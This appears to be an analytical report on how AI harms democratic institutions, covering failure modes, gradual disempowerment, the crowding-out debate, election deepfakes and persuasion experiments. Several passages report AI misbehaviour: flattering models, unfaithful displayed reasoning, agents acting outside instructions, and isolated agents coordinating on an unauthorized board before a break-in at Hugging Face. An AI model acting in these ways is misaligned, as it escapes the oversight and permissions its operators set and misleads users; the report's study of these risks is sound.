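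Suppose an agency verifies the identity of everyone who comments on a new regulation, so no bots get through. If most people now use AI to write their comments, officials can't tell a citizen who spent a weekend on the subject from one who spent a minute. The polish, quality of argument and number of comments used to be rough signs of how much people knew and cared. They no longer are, so the agency misreads the public even though nobody has cheated.

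The draft identifies seven ways in which the loop can fail.

| Failure | How it happens | Evidence in the draft |
|---|---|---|
| Belief homogenization | Many people rely on a few similar models, so public debate contains fewer kinds of argument | In an experiment, people who wrote with an opinionated model moved toward its views |
| Belief reinforcement | Assistants that remember and flatter their users harden the views users already hold | OpenAI rolled back an overly agreeable version of GPT-4o in April 2025 |
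| Congested bureaucracy | Cheap, plausible submissions overwhelm the staff who have to read them | After the 2020 US election, activists' records requests tied up election staff in Maricopa County, Arizona |
| Epistemic flood | Content costs far less to produce than to check | The fake Biden call reached about 25,000 voters, and investigators in several states had to trace it |
| Unauditable authority | Nobody can reconstruct how an AI-assisted decision came about | The reasoning that models display may not be the reasoning they used |
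| Normative centralization | Governments that buy AI also import its developer's rules about what it may say and do | Most countries can't train leading models themselves |
| Power concentration | Institutions come to need citizens less and AI providers more | Automation has increasingly displaced workers since the 1980s |

Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues argue that all seven failures are already visible to varying degrees, and that none requires AI to automate human work completely. Congested bureaucracy, for instance, requires only that writing a complaint becomes much easier than reading one. The fake Biden call did happen, but the trouble in Maricopa County shows only that requests can swamp an office, because activists sent them without advanced AI. The writing experiment found an effect on individuals, and a narrower national debate is an inference from that result.

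For power concentration, the draft relies mainly on economic trends, expectations about armies and the history of oil states, although it describes autonomous weapons as "largely developmental". The claim about full automation is also least convincing here, because a government that still needs half its soldiers and taxpayers has to keep them fairly content.

The draft also argues that better-behaved AI would prevent only some of these harms. A model that refused to impersonate politicians would have stopped the fake Biden call, but it would not prevent a flood of honest comments. Some harms even come from efforts to make models safe. Training a model to be helpful and uncontroversial narrows the ideas it expresses, and a model that follows its developer's rules perfectly brings those rules into every ministry that buys it.

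Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues distinguish all this from sudden loss of control. They place their work closer to gradual disempowerment and aim to supply its institutional details. A reader who considered rogue AI absurd could therefore accept most of the seven failures. Bengio and Stuart Russell, both known for warning about uncontrolled AI, are coauthors of the draft. But according to a note, only the corresponding author necessarily endorses every claim, so their authorship is little evidence for any particular claim.

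The draft's section on alternative views answers two objections. The first is that societies will adapt by themselves, as they did to the printing press and the internet. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues reply that institutions may have years this time instead of decades, and that AI could weaken the organizations that would do the adapting. The second objection is that good alignment will prevent the harm. They reject this because cheaply produced content and lost jobs would remain.

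Their own recommendations contain some evidence that institutions can adapt, though only from one country and for a fairly narrow harm. In 2024, after fake ads impersonating public figures spread on social media in Taiwan, the government brought 447 randomly selected citizens together online to propose rules. A law passed with support from several parties, and impersonation ads fell by 94% within a year.

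### Collapse and singularity

Allen and Weyl (2024), in *The Real Dangers of Generative AI*, describe two dangers for democracy, which they call collapse and singularity. They use "singularity" to mean political and economic power, public or private, so concentrated that it escapes democratic control. Most writing about AI uses the word for a point at which machines improve themselves beyond human understanding. Allen and Weyl think the enormous cost of building the models and the race between developers could produce this concentration of power.

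Danielle Allen, a political philosopher at Harvard, explains collapse and singularity in a 2026 interview, Gultasli's *Prof. Allen*. Collapse happens when misinformation, deepfakes and failing systems for proving identity leave citizens unable to rely on the information that self-government requires. Singularity can come from concentrated wealth or from control of data and surveillance. The Journal of Democracy's *Safeguarding Democracy for the AI Era*, a selection of its essays, instead describes collapse as the loss of "democratic control over key state functions". That sounds closer to uncontrolled AI than Allen's own explanation.

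Neither danger depends on AGI. When asked whether a few AI companies were becoming a new kind of private power, Allen answered that the problem had "already emerged". She compares the present to the American Gilded Age of the late nineteenth century, when industrial monopolies sought political control until antitrust policy broke them up. She also cites Elon Musk, who controls about half the world's satellites and can intervene directly in relations between states.

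On this view, an assessment team could start measuring power concentration now by looking at ownership, data and surveillance. But a company that influences a government is still a long way from a ruler who no longer needs citizens. Allen's own comparisons suggest the trend can reverse. Governments once let colonial trading companies such as the East India Company grow beyond their control, then spent much of the nineteenth century struggling with them. She expects another hard struggle and thinks nation-states can win it.

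### Whether a weakened democracy could govern stronger AI

The case for one process also rests on the claim in the WFD brief for the 2023 summit that a democracy weakened by AI now could not control frontier AI later. One mechanism is a loss of trust, since the public may stop believing that government can keep pace with the technology if serious harms appear soon. Faked evidence makes this worse, because it lets politicians dismiss real evidence as fake. In India, a state legislator claimed that AI had fabricated a recording in which he accused party members of corruption, although experts thought it was probably genuine. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues add that deciding what "safe" AI means and holding developers to it requires working institutions.

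The feedback claim doesn't depend on knowing whether frontier AI will become dangerous. Read's *Annex A* to the same brief sets out both sides of that debate, from Dario Amodei's estimate of a 10% to 25% chance that AI goes wrong on the scale of civilization to François Chollet's view that no existing technique could cause human extinction.

The evidence that AI does some damage to democratic institutions is stronger than the evidence that damaged institutions lose control of AI. Allen thinks Europe has regulated technology companies better than the United States, and blames the American failure on money in politics and the erosion of voting rights. If she is right, a damaged democracy does govern AI badly, but much of the damage had causes other than AI.

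China is a harder case for the claim. Jedlička (2026) points out in *Why do we need social singularity?* that China has binding rules on generative AI and that the Communist Party's grip on the economy lets it control the technology more tightly. A country without democracy may therefore keep AI under control, although its citizens have little control over the people who do so. An assessment of democratic harm should count the citizens' lack of control as a loss, but WFD warned of a different loss.

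The claim that present and future harms are one process is easier to defend in a modest form. Damage to courts, regulators and elections makes it harder for the public to hold AI developers to account. This gives people who fear AGI a reason to want present harms repaired, but it is not evidence that AGI is coming.

### Weak endings behind strong beginnings

Treating present and future harms as one process makes it easy to mistake evidence for the early steps for evidence of the later ones. A report might begin with the New Hampshire call, move on to lost trust and automated ministries, and end with people who have no influence over their own government. Readers who know that the call happened may be just as confident about the later steps. But the whole sequence is less likely than any single step. If five steps are each 80% likely once the previous one has happened, all five will happen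 only about a third of the time, and nobody has reliable figures for the later steps in gradual disempowerment.

Slow processes also give people time to resist. Jedlička objects that both Kasirzadeh and Kulveit et al. consider only feedback that makes matters worse. In 1811 and 1812, English textile workers known as Luddites smashed power looms, and farm laborers attacked threshing machines in the 1830s. Resistance to AI has already included hunger strikes and attempts to sabotage models by corrupting their training data. Jedlička also expects AI's effects to differ between countries, which fits poorly with disempowerment that is "global and permanent". The EU's worker protections, for example, might soften job losses. He uses "social singularity" to mean the point at which expectations about advanced AI provoke a reaction strong enough to change its course before it arrives.

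The criticism is fair but somewhat overstated. Kulveit and colleagues do address why people wouldn't notice and stop the process, arguing that those who gain from automation would use their growing influence to protect it. Kasirzadeh's diagram of accumulating harm allows for partial recoveries. The Luddites' revolt was short-lived, and the machines stayed. Jedlička concedes that a suppressed revolt could strengthen the existing order, and he doesn't claim to predict the outcome. His examples show that people rarely accept such changes passively, but not that their resistance succeeds.

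Gradual disempowerment is also hard to refute. In its milder form, human influence shrinks while incomes rise and elections continue, so prosperity and regular elections don't disprove it. In Kulveit and colleagues' simplified model, wages grow at first and collapse later, so the healthy American employment figures Thompson reported in 2026 don't count against it. They do propose things to measure, such as labor's share of GDP, the fraction of major corporate decisions that AI makes, and the proportion of popular content that people create. If labor's share stayed near 60% long after AI had spread through the economy, that would be strong evidence against the economic part of the theory.

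One can also reject the division between near and far harms without accepting the most extreme scenarios. Loi, Müller and Spielkamp (2025), in *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, a position paper from the advocacy group AlgorithmWatch, take short-, mid- and long-term risks seriously but think talk of "superintelligence" undermines effective governance. Jackson and Woolley likewise look decades ahead without relying on AGI.

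A team that adopts the one-process view could trace each harm forward step by step and mark where the evidence stops. For congested bureaucracy, the evidence covers most of the steps, because offices have already struggled with floods of requests and AI makes such requests easier to write. For power concentration, the evidence stops much earlier, somewhere between companies influencing governments and governments no longer needing their citizens.

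## Whether attention to future AI crowds out present harms

Tracing harms into the future takes pages and staff time that a team could spend on harms people already suffer. Many critics of the AGI chapter make the same complaint about society as a whole. They argue that advanced-AI scenarios draw some of the limited attention of the public, legislators and funders away from present harms.

The argument that attention to future AI crowds out present harms became prominent just after the extinction statement of May 2023. In June the editors of *Nature* published "Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". *Big bang, low bar*, a reply to it, quotes their view that "fearmongering narratives about existential risks are not constructive". That month the AI researcher Timnit Gebru told a conference that talk of existential threat was a diversion by people who had invested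 heavily in AI companies. The philosopher David Thorstad added in 2024 that political leaders use such talk to draw attention away from their failure to deal with present problems. Noema's *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk* describes a mechanism for this crowding out, in which people take cues from one another about what to attend to, so a society's attention gathers on a few subjects.

### Whether attention is zero-sum

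Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues reconstructed the argument from articles and interviews like these in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025), because academics had rarely examined it closely. Their version has two premises. The first is that talk of existential risk raises hype and investment, lets technology executives dominate policy debate, turns companies' public statements toward the future, and leads politicians to write laws for AI that doesn't exist yet. The second is that these effects distract from the harms AI causes today.

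They doubt most of the first premise. Funding for generative AI rose nearly eightfold in 2023, to $25.2 billion, but they think ChatGPT is a simpler explanation than warnings of extinction. They answer the claim about politicians with the example of Gavin Newsom, the governor of California, who signed bills on deepfakes in 2024 and vetoed one on catastrophic risk. That example is dated, since California's Senate Bill 53 now requires developers to report loss of control. But the state now has both kinds of law, which supports their broader point that legislators can deal with both present harms and future risks.

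Even if all four effects are real, present harms lose out only if the second premise holds and attention is zero-sum, meaning that one subject's gain is the other's loss. Attention can be limited without being zero-sum between these two subjects. Someone who spends ten minutes reading about runaway AI might otherwise have read an article on biased hiring software or a football report. The Noema essay itself warned that concern about AI extinction would draw attention away from climate change and pandemics, which are not AI harms. Swoboda and colleagues do accept some trade-offs. For example, a developer worried about present harm might prioritize removing biased material from training data, while one worried about extinction might think that ineffective.

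Uuk and coauthors conclude that there is little support for the argument that attention to future AI crowds out attention to present harms. Uuk's employer, the Future of Life Institute, has an interest in that conclusion. The coauthors also ask critics for proof of causation while calling some of their own evidence only "suggestive", including steady or rising online searches for AI ethics and continued grants to organizations that work on it. The paper gives good reason to think that nobody has demonstrated crowding out, but weaker reason to think that it doesn't happen.

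Calling the scenario a distraction also assumes that it deserves less attention than it gets. In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) used language models to break down the arguments of guests on the Lex Fridman podcast. When they paired optimistic and pessimistic conclusions about existential risk, the two conclusions contradicted each other in 82% of pairs, compared with 37% for jobs. On both subjects, the two sides differed mainly over forecasts and what causes what. Podcast guests are not a representative sample of experts, but the results suggest that two people could agree that uncontrolled AI had taken money from work on bias and still disagree about whether that was a mistake.

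### What frightening headlines do to readers

*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) is the main direct test of whether attention to future AI crowds out present harms. It reports three online survey experiments run in 2024 with 10,800 people: 3,000 Americans in February, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June.

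One group of participants read five headlines, each with a few lines of text, about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. A second group read about immediate harms, a third read about benefits, and a control group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* to keep the tone the same across topics. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing each kind of outcome, how likely the outcome was within ten years, and how large its impact would be. Not every study used all three ratings.

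The existential headlines raised readers' ratings of AI's capability to cause an existential catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first study and by 0.25 in the third. If they also distracted readers from immediate harms, ratings of those harms should have fallen. The table gives the headlines' effect on these ratings. The adjusted p-value is the probability of seeing a difference at least that large if the headlines had no effect, corrected for the number of hypotheses tested.

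| Rating of immediate harms | Study | Scale | Effect | Adjusted p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | 1 | 1 to 5 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| Capability | 3 | 1 to 5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| Capability | 3 | 1 to 10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood | 2 | 1 to 10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| Likelihood | 3 | 1 to 10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact | 2 | 1 to 10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| Impact | 3 | 1 to 10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

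Six of the seven effects are positive, though only the first is clearly distinguishable from zero. The one negative effect is in the second study, where the impact rating fell by 0.42 points, as the critics would predict, and just missed the usual 0.05 threshold for significance. The larger third study didn't reproduce the drop, so chance is a plausible explanation, but readers couldn't tell from the article's title that one result came so close.

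All groups rated AI as more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and thought the immediate harms more likely. This fits poorly with the idea that the public is preoccupied with existential risk.

The design also does not test the kind of displacement that critics worry about most. Because the control group read no headlines, stories about extinction did not replace stories about bias, as they might on a front page. Participants could also rate both dangers as highly as they liked, whereas a minister with time for one bill has to choose. They read five headlines in one sitting, which is far less exposure than months of news coverage.

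In a statement from the University of Zurich, Hoes said only that discussion of long-term risks doesn't "automatically" come at the expense of present ones. The blog post *Worries About AI Are Usually Complements Not Substitutes* took the experiments to refute the distraction claim altogether. Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026) are more careful in *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*. They think the results weigh against distraction in individuals but leave open what happens to agendas, funding and regulators' attention.

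### Summits and safety institutes

Displacement should be easier to see in an agenda, which has limited space, than in people's opinions. At Britain's 2023 summit at Bletchley Park, four roundtables dealt with risks. Three covered subjects close to existential risk, and the fourth had to cover democracy, human rights, civil rights, fairness and equality together. The organizers justified this by saying that existing international processes and national governments could deal better with bias, misinformation and lost jobs.

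Domínguez Hernández, Katell and colleagues (2024), in *Mapping the individual, social, and biospheric impacts of Foundation Models*, describe a "visibility gap" between real-world consequences and speculative risks. They reviewed 167 papers on the large general-purpose models behind chatbots and sorted the harms to individuals, society and the natural world into 14 categories. They argue that, despite this evidence, the summit and the G7's Hiroshima process, a set of talks on AI among rich democracies, prioritized speculative catastrophes.

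The review by Domínguez Hernández and colleagues shows that officials had plenty of research on present harms to draw on. It doesn't measure how much time officials spent on present harms or on future AI, or show that the summit would have discussed bias if extinction hadn't been on the agenda. Without that topic, Britain might not have held a summit. According to the review, the communities AI harms most have little say in decisions about it. If so, present harms might get a low priority even when nobody mentions superintelligence.

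In February 2025 the British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. According to the government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, the institute "will not focus on bias or freedom of speech". In a letter to a parliamentary committee, Kyle (2025), then technology secretary, wrote that his department was handling those matters through other work, including a grant program called the Fairness Innovation Challenge.

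The sums were very different. DSIT's *The Fairness Innovation Challenge* (2025), a paper from Kyle's department, puts the program's grants at just over £465,000. The department's research plans allot the institute £66 million in one year and then £60 million a year until 2029/30. But a one-off grant competition is hard to compare with an annual budget, and these figures leave out what Britain's equality and data protection regulators spend on bias.

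It is also doubtful that future scenarios pushed bias out of the institute's work. Kyle listed work on weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse, and criminals already use AI for the last two. He did add that risks might come "from the models themselves", but only near the end of the letter. In The Independent's *Experts 'deeply concerned' as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI*, critics described the change as a move from safety to national security. Kyle insisted that the institute's work wouldn't change. If he was right, the institute had never done much on bias, so the new name displaced little of that work.

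A few months later, the American institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* directs it to concentrate on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons", which singles out neither bias nor uncontrolled AI. The center is also small, with a budget of $10 million a year according to Mint's *AI oversight*. Both countries had new governments, whose priorities explain the changes at least as well as competition between present and future harms does.

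The EU Code of Practice is a better example of crowding out, because it made assessing the risk of loss of control compulsory and assessing discrimination optional. But discrimination would have been a poor fit for the Code's focus on the most capable models even if the drafters had never considered loss of control.

### Money and research

Loi and colleagues argue that work on present risks and work on long-term risks could in theory support each other, but not when funders treat extinction as categorically more important. They note that Open Philanthropy, a large American funder, has put $336 million into AI safety research focused on alignment. They also describe a fellowship it funded as a route into lawmaking. The fellowship placed an adviser with Senator Martin Heinrich, who later became one of four senators leading the Senate's work on AI policy.

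The $336 million would be evidence of crowding out only if some of it would otherwise have gone to present harms. A funder drawn to AI by fear of catastrophe might otherwise have spent the money on pandemics. Grants for present harms continued after the warnings of spring 2023. That August, the Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased AI, $1.33 million over three years, after giving it $570,000 over five years in 2021. In November, ten American philanthropies promised more than $200 million for work on current harms. Foundations decide slowly, however, so grants made within months of a surge in attention are weak evidence of its longer effects.

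Papers on AI ethics and AI safety mostly ignore each other's field. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, collected 3,555 papers published up to July 2025, about half from the two main conferences on AI ethics and half from work on AI safety. They used a language model to rate how much each paper engaged with the other field, and checked a sample of the ratings themselves. About 95% of the papers engaged with the other field barely or not at all. Outright attacks on the other field's framing appeared in 1.5% of the ethics papers and 0.3% of the safety papers.

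The near-equal number of papers doesn't show that the fields are the same size, because Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh chose which conferences and laboratories to include. The separation between the fields suggests that they seldom compete for the same researchers' time, though they may compete for the same grants. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh also warn that when each field keeps to its own agenda, both can neglect problems they share. Power concentration looks like one such problem, since it involves both accountability and very capable AI.

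### Whether one worry feeds another

Concern about one kind of harm might raise concern about the other. The first of Hoes and Gilardi's experiments offers some support, because people who read about extinction rated AI as slightly more capable of causing immediate harm. The effect was smaller and no longer clear in the third experiment. Opinion polls can't settle this, because most people could worry about both dangers without either worry causing the other.

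Attention to present harms may affect concern about future AI more than the reverse. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, argue that warnings of extinction haven't led to sustained public action, partly because people avoid thinking about death and can't connect the danger to their own lives. They tested messages on 1,063 people and report that concern about AI rises when the messages are about lost jobs, damaged relationships or mental health. Several of the researchers work for organizations that want the public to demand more regulation, so they have a practical interest in finding messages that work. If their findings are right, people who fear uncontrolled AI have a reason to talk about present harms, even if they consider those harms less important.

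Events in Britain in the fall of 2026 fit this account. The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* links the government's new spending to security incidents involving OpenAI and Anthropic models during testing, and to worries about hacking. The incidents had already happened, although some resembled the early steps of a loss of control.

techUK's *Budget Bytes* (2026), a trade association's summary, counts more than £415 million for AI security in the October budget, including £165 million for biological threats and £120 million more for the AI Security Institute. Professional Security's *Budget comments* (2026) adds £40 million for a unit to investigate "rogue agentic incidents", in which AI agents act outside their instructions. The government also found money for one present or near-term harm. HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for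 AI* (2026) promises £10 million a year to study how AI will change jobs.

Neither techUK's summary nor the Treasury's announcement highlights money for elections or public debate. Security may have crowded them out, the government may fund them elsewhere, or it may not have funded them anyway. A single year's budget can't show which.

### A study that could settle it

A better test would track budgets and bills through a surge of attention such as the one in September 2026, when Coxon's resignation and a series of security incidents put AI risk in the news. Researchers could collect every AI-related budget line, bill, committee hearing and parliamentary question in several countries from two years before the surge to two years after. Coders who didn't know each item's date would sort the items by the harm they addressed. They could start from existing categories, such as those in *Mapping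 U.S. Federal AI Governance Against Sector Vulnerability* (2026), which range from governance failure to AI with dangerous capabilities, and add one for elections.

If attention to future AI crowds out present harms, spending and legislation on present harms should fall below their earlier trend after that attention surges, and fall furthest where news coverage of future AI was heaviest. If the two concerns reinforce each other, spending and legislation on both should rise. A study would also have to separate new money from money taken from other work. An extra £120 million for an institute takes nothing from work on bias if the Treasury adds it to the total, but it may if a department has to find it within a fixed budget.

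Some changes would look like crowding out but have other causes. In 2025 the White House asked NIST, for political reasons, to remove misinformation from its framework, and a simple count would include that as a loss for present harms. The American midterm elections in November 2026 would tend to hide any crowding out, since campaigns draw attention to deepfakes regardless of developments at OpenAI. The researchers could reduce both problems by comparing countries with different governments and election dates. They could also begin with the surge in attention to future AI in spring 2023, for which more than three years of budgets and bills already exist.

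## How well documented each kind of harm is

Tracking budgets and bills would show which harms get attention, but whether those are the right harms depends partly on how well the evidence supports each one. The same test can apply to all of them, because any harm from AI to a democracy involves the same steps. A system must have some ability, somebody must use it (or the system must act by itself), the result must reach voters or institutions, and it must leave them worse off. Researchers have usually observed some of these steps and inferred the others. Old forecasts also help, because anyone can compare them with what happened.

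### The 2024 elections

Before the 2024 elections, Věra Jourová, a vice president of the European Commission, compared deepfakes of politicians to "an atomic bomb", according to Calvet-Bademunt's article for the think tank The Future of Free Speech. In their Knight First Amendment Institute essay, Felix Simon and Sacha Altay cite similar warnings, including one of a "tech-enabled Armageddon", and a large survey in which 86% of AI researchers were significantly or extremely concerned about AI and false information.

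The fakes did appear, but three weeks before the US vote GZERO Media judged that AI had so far had minimal effects on the election. It listed a Republican Party ad, the fake Biden call and false pictures of Taylor Swift endorsing Donald Trump. Calvet-Bademunt reports that the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for AI, found no significant evidence that AI had altered results in several elections, including those in Britain and France. According to Libertarian Guide's *AI Isn't Destabilizing Elections*, Narayanan and Kapoor examined 78 pieces of AI-made political content from that year's elections, and their findings also suggested that the fears were overblown.

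Simon and Altay attribute the failed predictions to the difficulty of changing many people's minds with any tool. They cite an analysis of 40 field experiments in which campaign contact and advertising had, on average, no effect on whom Americans chose in general elections. In another experiment, more than 1.7 million persuadable voters saw an average of 754 political ads each over eight months, with only small effects on turnout. Forecasters had assumed that the main obstacle to manipulating an election was producing convincing lies. Generative AI removed that obstacle, but voters still had little attention to spare and strong party loyalties.

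This record is limited because nobody can rerun an election without the deepfakes, and a study that finds no significant evidence of an effect could miss a shift of half a percentage point. Simon and Altay were also skeptical before 2024. Most of their evidence concerns advertisements and other one-way messages, so it doesn't settle what a chatbot could do in a long conversation.

One case from 2024 suggests that people may have been looking for the wrong harm. A viral claim held that photographs of a crowd at Kamala Harris's plane were fake because the side of the plane didn't reflect the people. The Atlantic Council (2024), an American think tank, explains that the plane stood at an angle to the crowd, and that thousands of people and many journalists saw the crowd. It is documented that people dismissed a real picture as fake after months of warnings about AI deception. We can only guess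 whether the warnings made them more likely to do so, since politicians and their supporters called photographs fake long before generative AI.

### The midterms of November 2026

By October 2026 the warnings had returned, as in The Fulcrum's *AI Disinformation Could Be One of the Biggest Threats* (2026). The Brennan Center, an American institute that works on elections, had tested popular chatbots between February and August. Ahmed (2026), in *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms*, reports that they consistently rebutted election conspiracy theories, but that most couldn't recognize AI-made images, audio or video, even their own. Political Wire's *The Many Ways AI Could Disrupt the Midterms* (2026) quotes an account of similar tests, in which several chatbots produced realistic photos of a man stuffing ballots into a mailbox. These tests show what chatbots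 will do on request, but don't measure how many people made such requests or believed the pictures.

Campaigns certainly used AI. The Wesleyan Media Project, which tracks political advertising, found that spending on AI-generated ads rose from about $50,000 in 2024 to more than $187 million, according to CNA's *Why AI ads and foreign meddling did not seem to sway the US midterm elections*. Wesleyan's researchers identified close to 300 such ads. One showed Abdul El-Sayed, a Democratic candidate for the Senate in Michigan, laughing at cards that read "Celebrate 9/11". Another showed James Talarico, the Democrat running in Texas, defacing a Bible with a crayon. An earlier Wesleyan count, cited in the Jewish Exponent's *When Seeing Isn't Believing*, found that only about a quarter of the ads disclosed their use of AI.

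Both men won, and so did their party nationally. KPBS's *AI-generated political ads didn't sway voters but they're probably not going anywhere* (2026) reports that more than 90% of the money went to support Republicans. Strategists from both parties told KPBS that the ads weren't pivotal or memorable, partly because many were absurd. According to CNA, the expected surge in foreign activity around election day didn't happen, and there was no sign that anyone had hacked voting systems or changed ballot counts.

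Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, argues that if the ads had changed minds late in the campaign, Republicans should have done better than their polls. Instead, polls in key races underestimated Democrats by about four points. This is weak evidence, because polls miss for many reasons and Republicans might have lost by more without the ads. But it does rule out an effect large enough to compare with an atomic bomb.

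Saifuddin Ahmed, a communication researcher in Singapore, told CNA that the bigger threat may be a slow erosion of trust in institutions, which election results can't capture. In a poll cited by KPBS, about 61% of Americans were concerned that misleading deepfakes had affected the election, including 66% of Republicans and 58% of Democrats. Ahmed's claim is plausible, but a single poll about concern doesn't measure a decline in trust. Researchers would need to ask the same questions about trust over many years and separate AI's effect from everything else that makes people distrust elections.

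Some operations may also have gone unnoticed, and falsehoods in private messaging apps are hard to trace. Saifuddin Ahmed thinks it is too early to say whether companies' safeguards worked, since researchers rely on the social media companies for data. Seeing few incidents during an election is therefore reassuring about the public campaign, but less so about activity that is harder to observe.

### Persuasion in experiments

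AI has been far more persuasive in experiments than in elections. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner et al., 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 participants and 18,978 conversations. In the three on politics, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, exchanged text messages with an AI or a person who argued for it, and then rated their agreement again. These conversations typically lasted 14 minutes. A control group chatted with an AI about a non-political topic.

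The human persuaders had good reason to try hard, since most groups competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, chose the proposals they expected to argue best and spent about eight paid hours researching them. The table compares each group's effect on opinion with the AI's.

| Persuaders | Shift in opinion against control, in points | AI's lead, in points |
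|---|---|---|
| 132 members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| 87 top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| 56 elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| 43 of those debaters, after coaching with the AI that beat them | 9.7 | 4.1 |
| 19 professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |

The AI's advantage seems to come from volume. It wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 and took about 95 seconds. When the researchers restricted the AI to human reply length and speed, it only tied with the coached debaters. The number of checkable claims in a conversation was a better predictor of how far opinions moved than the number of accurate claims. Participants mostly could not tell which claims were false.

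The fourth experiment tested behavior. Participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking to an AI or to a canvasser from a firm that had raised money for the charity for years. Compared with the control group, the canvassers increased the average gift by 6.6 pence and the AI by 21.3 pence.

Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after the political conversations, and found that most of the persuasive effect had faded. Among those who answered, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' from 7.3 to 0.4, which is too small to distinguish from zero. Neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new donation decision. An AI that talks to a voter once in spring would therefore have little effect by November, although one that talks to the same voter every week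 might have a larger one.

Other experiments found a similar immediate effect. Vanguard's *AI chatbots can influence voters* (2025) describes studies in which a brief chat moved Trump supporters almost four points toward Harris on a 100-point scale. About one in 25 American respondents changed their stated vote, as did roughly one in ten in Canada and Poland. In *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, Chen, Kalla and Le (2026) tested seven models on 19,145 people and found the models more persuasive than standard campaign ads.

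AI can also persuade people of falsehoods. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) had chatbots argue for or against conspiracy theories with 3,996 Americans who were unsure about them. The chatbots could raise belief as well as lower it. But a later correction reversed the increase, and telling the chatbots to give only accurate information greatly reduced their ability to mislead.

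In all of these experiments, people had agreed to take part in the conversation. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) came closer to ordinary use. In that study, 3,160 people had access to a chatbot for eight weeks. One group's chatbot covertly argued against their existing view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up naturally. A second group had an ordinary chatbot, and a third had an ordinary chatbot and then one openly persuasive conversation.

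Eight weeks of covert argument moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, or 1 percentage point on a yes-or-no question about the policy. A single open conversation moved them by 0.36 standard deviations, or 21 points. Velez and colleagues conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracies, because a chatbot can't force anyone into an open argument.

The result is the best evidence so far on covert persuasion, but it concerns one policy over two months. A developer that slanted its chatbot's answers on every political subject, for hundreds of millions of users and for years, would be operating on a much larger scale. Even a one-point shift could decide a close race if it carried over to votes, but the experiment didn't test whether it would.

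Reaching people is the harder problem for an open campaign. Tadepalli reports that one campaign used chatbots to text voters in 2026 and got replies from only 1.7% of them. At that rate, a campaign that texted 100,000 people would get 1,700 replies. If one in 25 of those who replied changed their vote, as in the American experiment, the campaign would gain 68 votes. At the Canadian and Polish rate, it would gain 170. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, cites an estimate that, with the cost of reaching voters included, AI costs $48 to $75 per person persuaded, against $100 for traditional methods. That would be a useful saving, but it falls well short of what people feared in 2023.

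Disclosure may also reduce the effect. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) reports a British experiment with 1,500 people in July 2026, in which chatbots that disclosed their persuasive intent were less persuasive. A campaign that announces its chatbot's purpose would therefore lose part of the strong overt effect, though hiding the purpose would leave it with only the weak covert effect.

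### AI swarms

In *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy*, Schroeder, Cha and colleagues (2026) expect operators to run many AI personas that remember earlier exchanges, coordinate with one another and join online communities, so that readers mistake them for a real body of opinion. This is a projection of what existing techniques could achieve in combination, so an assessment shouldn't list it beside the fake Biden call as though both had happened.

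Observed operations have been cruder. *How Far Did They Go?* (2026) analyzes an experiment in which 34 covert AI accounts posted more than 1,500 comments over four months and tailored them to each user's apparent age, gender and politics. Because it examines the tactics in those comments, it is stronger evidence that such accounts can join public debate unannounced than that they change it. CNA describes a Russian operation in October 2026 that used more than 50 fake accounts and over 1,000 bots to publish more than 150,000 posts. It also cites an analysis that found three China-linked networks got most of their attention from their own accounts.

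According to Ahmed, Iranian operatives used ChatGPT to invent seven journalists and tried to place almost 100 stories in small and medium-sized publications, some of which printed them. Most of the stories were about relations between the United States and Iran, and nobody has shown that they changed readers' views.

The coordination that Schroeder and colleagues predict is better supported by evidence from outside politics. METR found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents communicated on an unauthorized message board during the July 2026 incident that ended in the break-in at Hugging Face. Those agents weren't trying to persuade anyone, but they organized themselves in large numbers, which no known influence campaign has been shown to do.

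### What is known about advanced AI

There is strong evidence about the abilities of advanced AI but almost none about damage to democracy. METR measures ability by a "time horizon", which is how long a skilled human would need for tasks that a model completes half the time. The horizon was about an hour in March 2025. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that by November 2026 public models had reached up to 27 hours on a new and harder set of tasks, and that the horizon was doubling about every 3.6 months.

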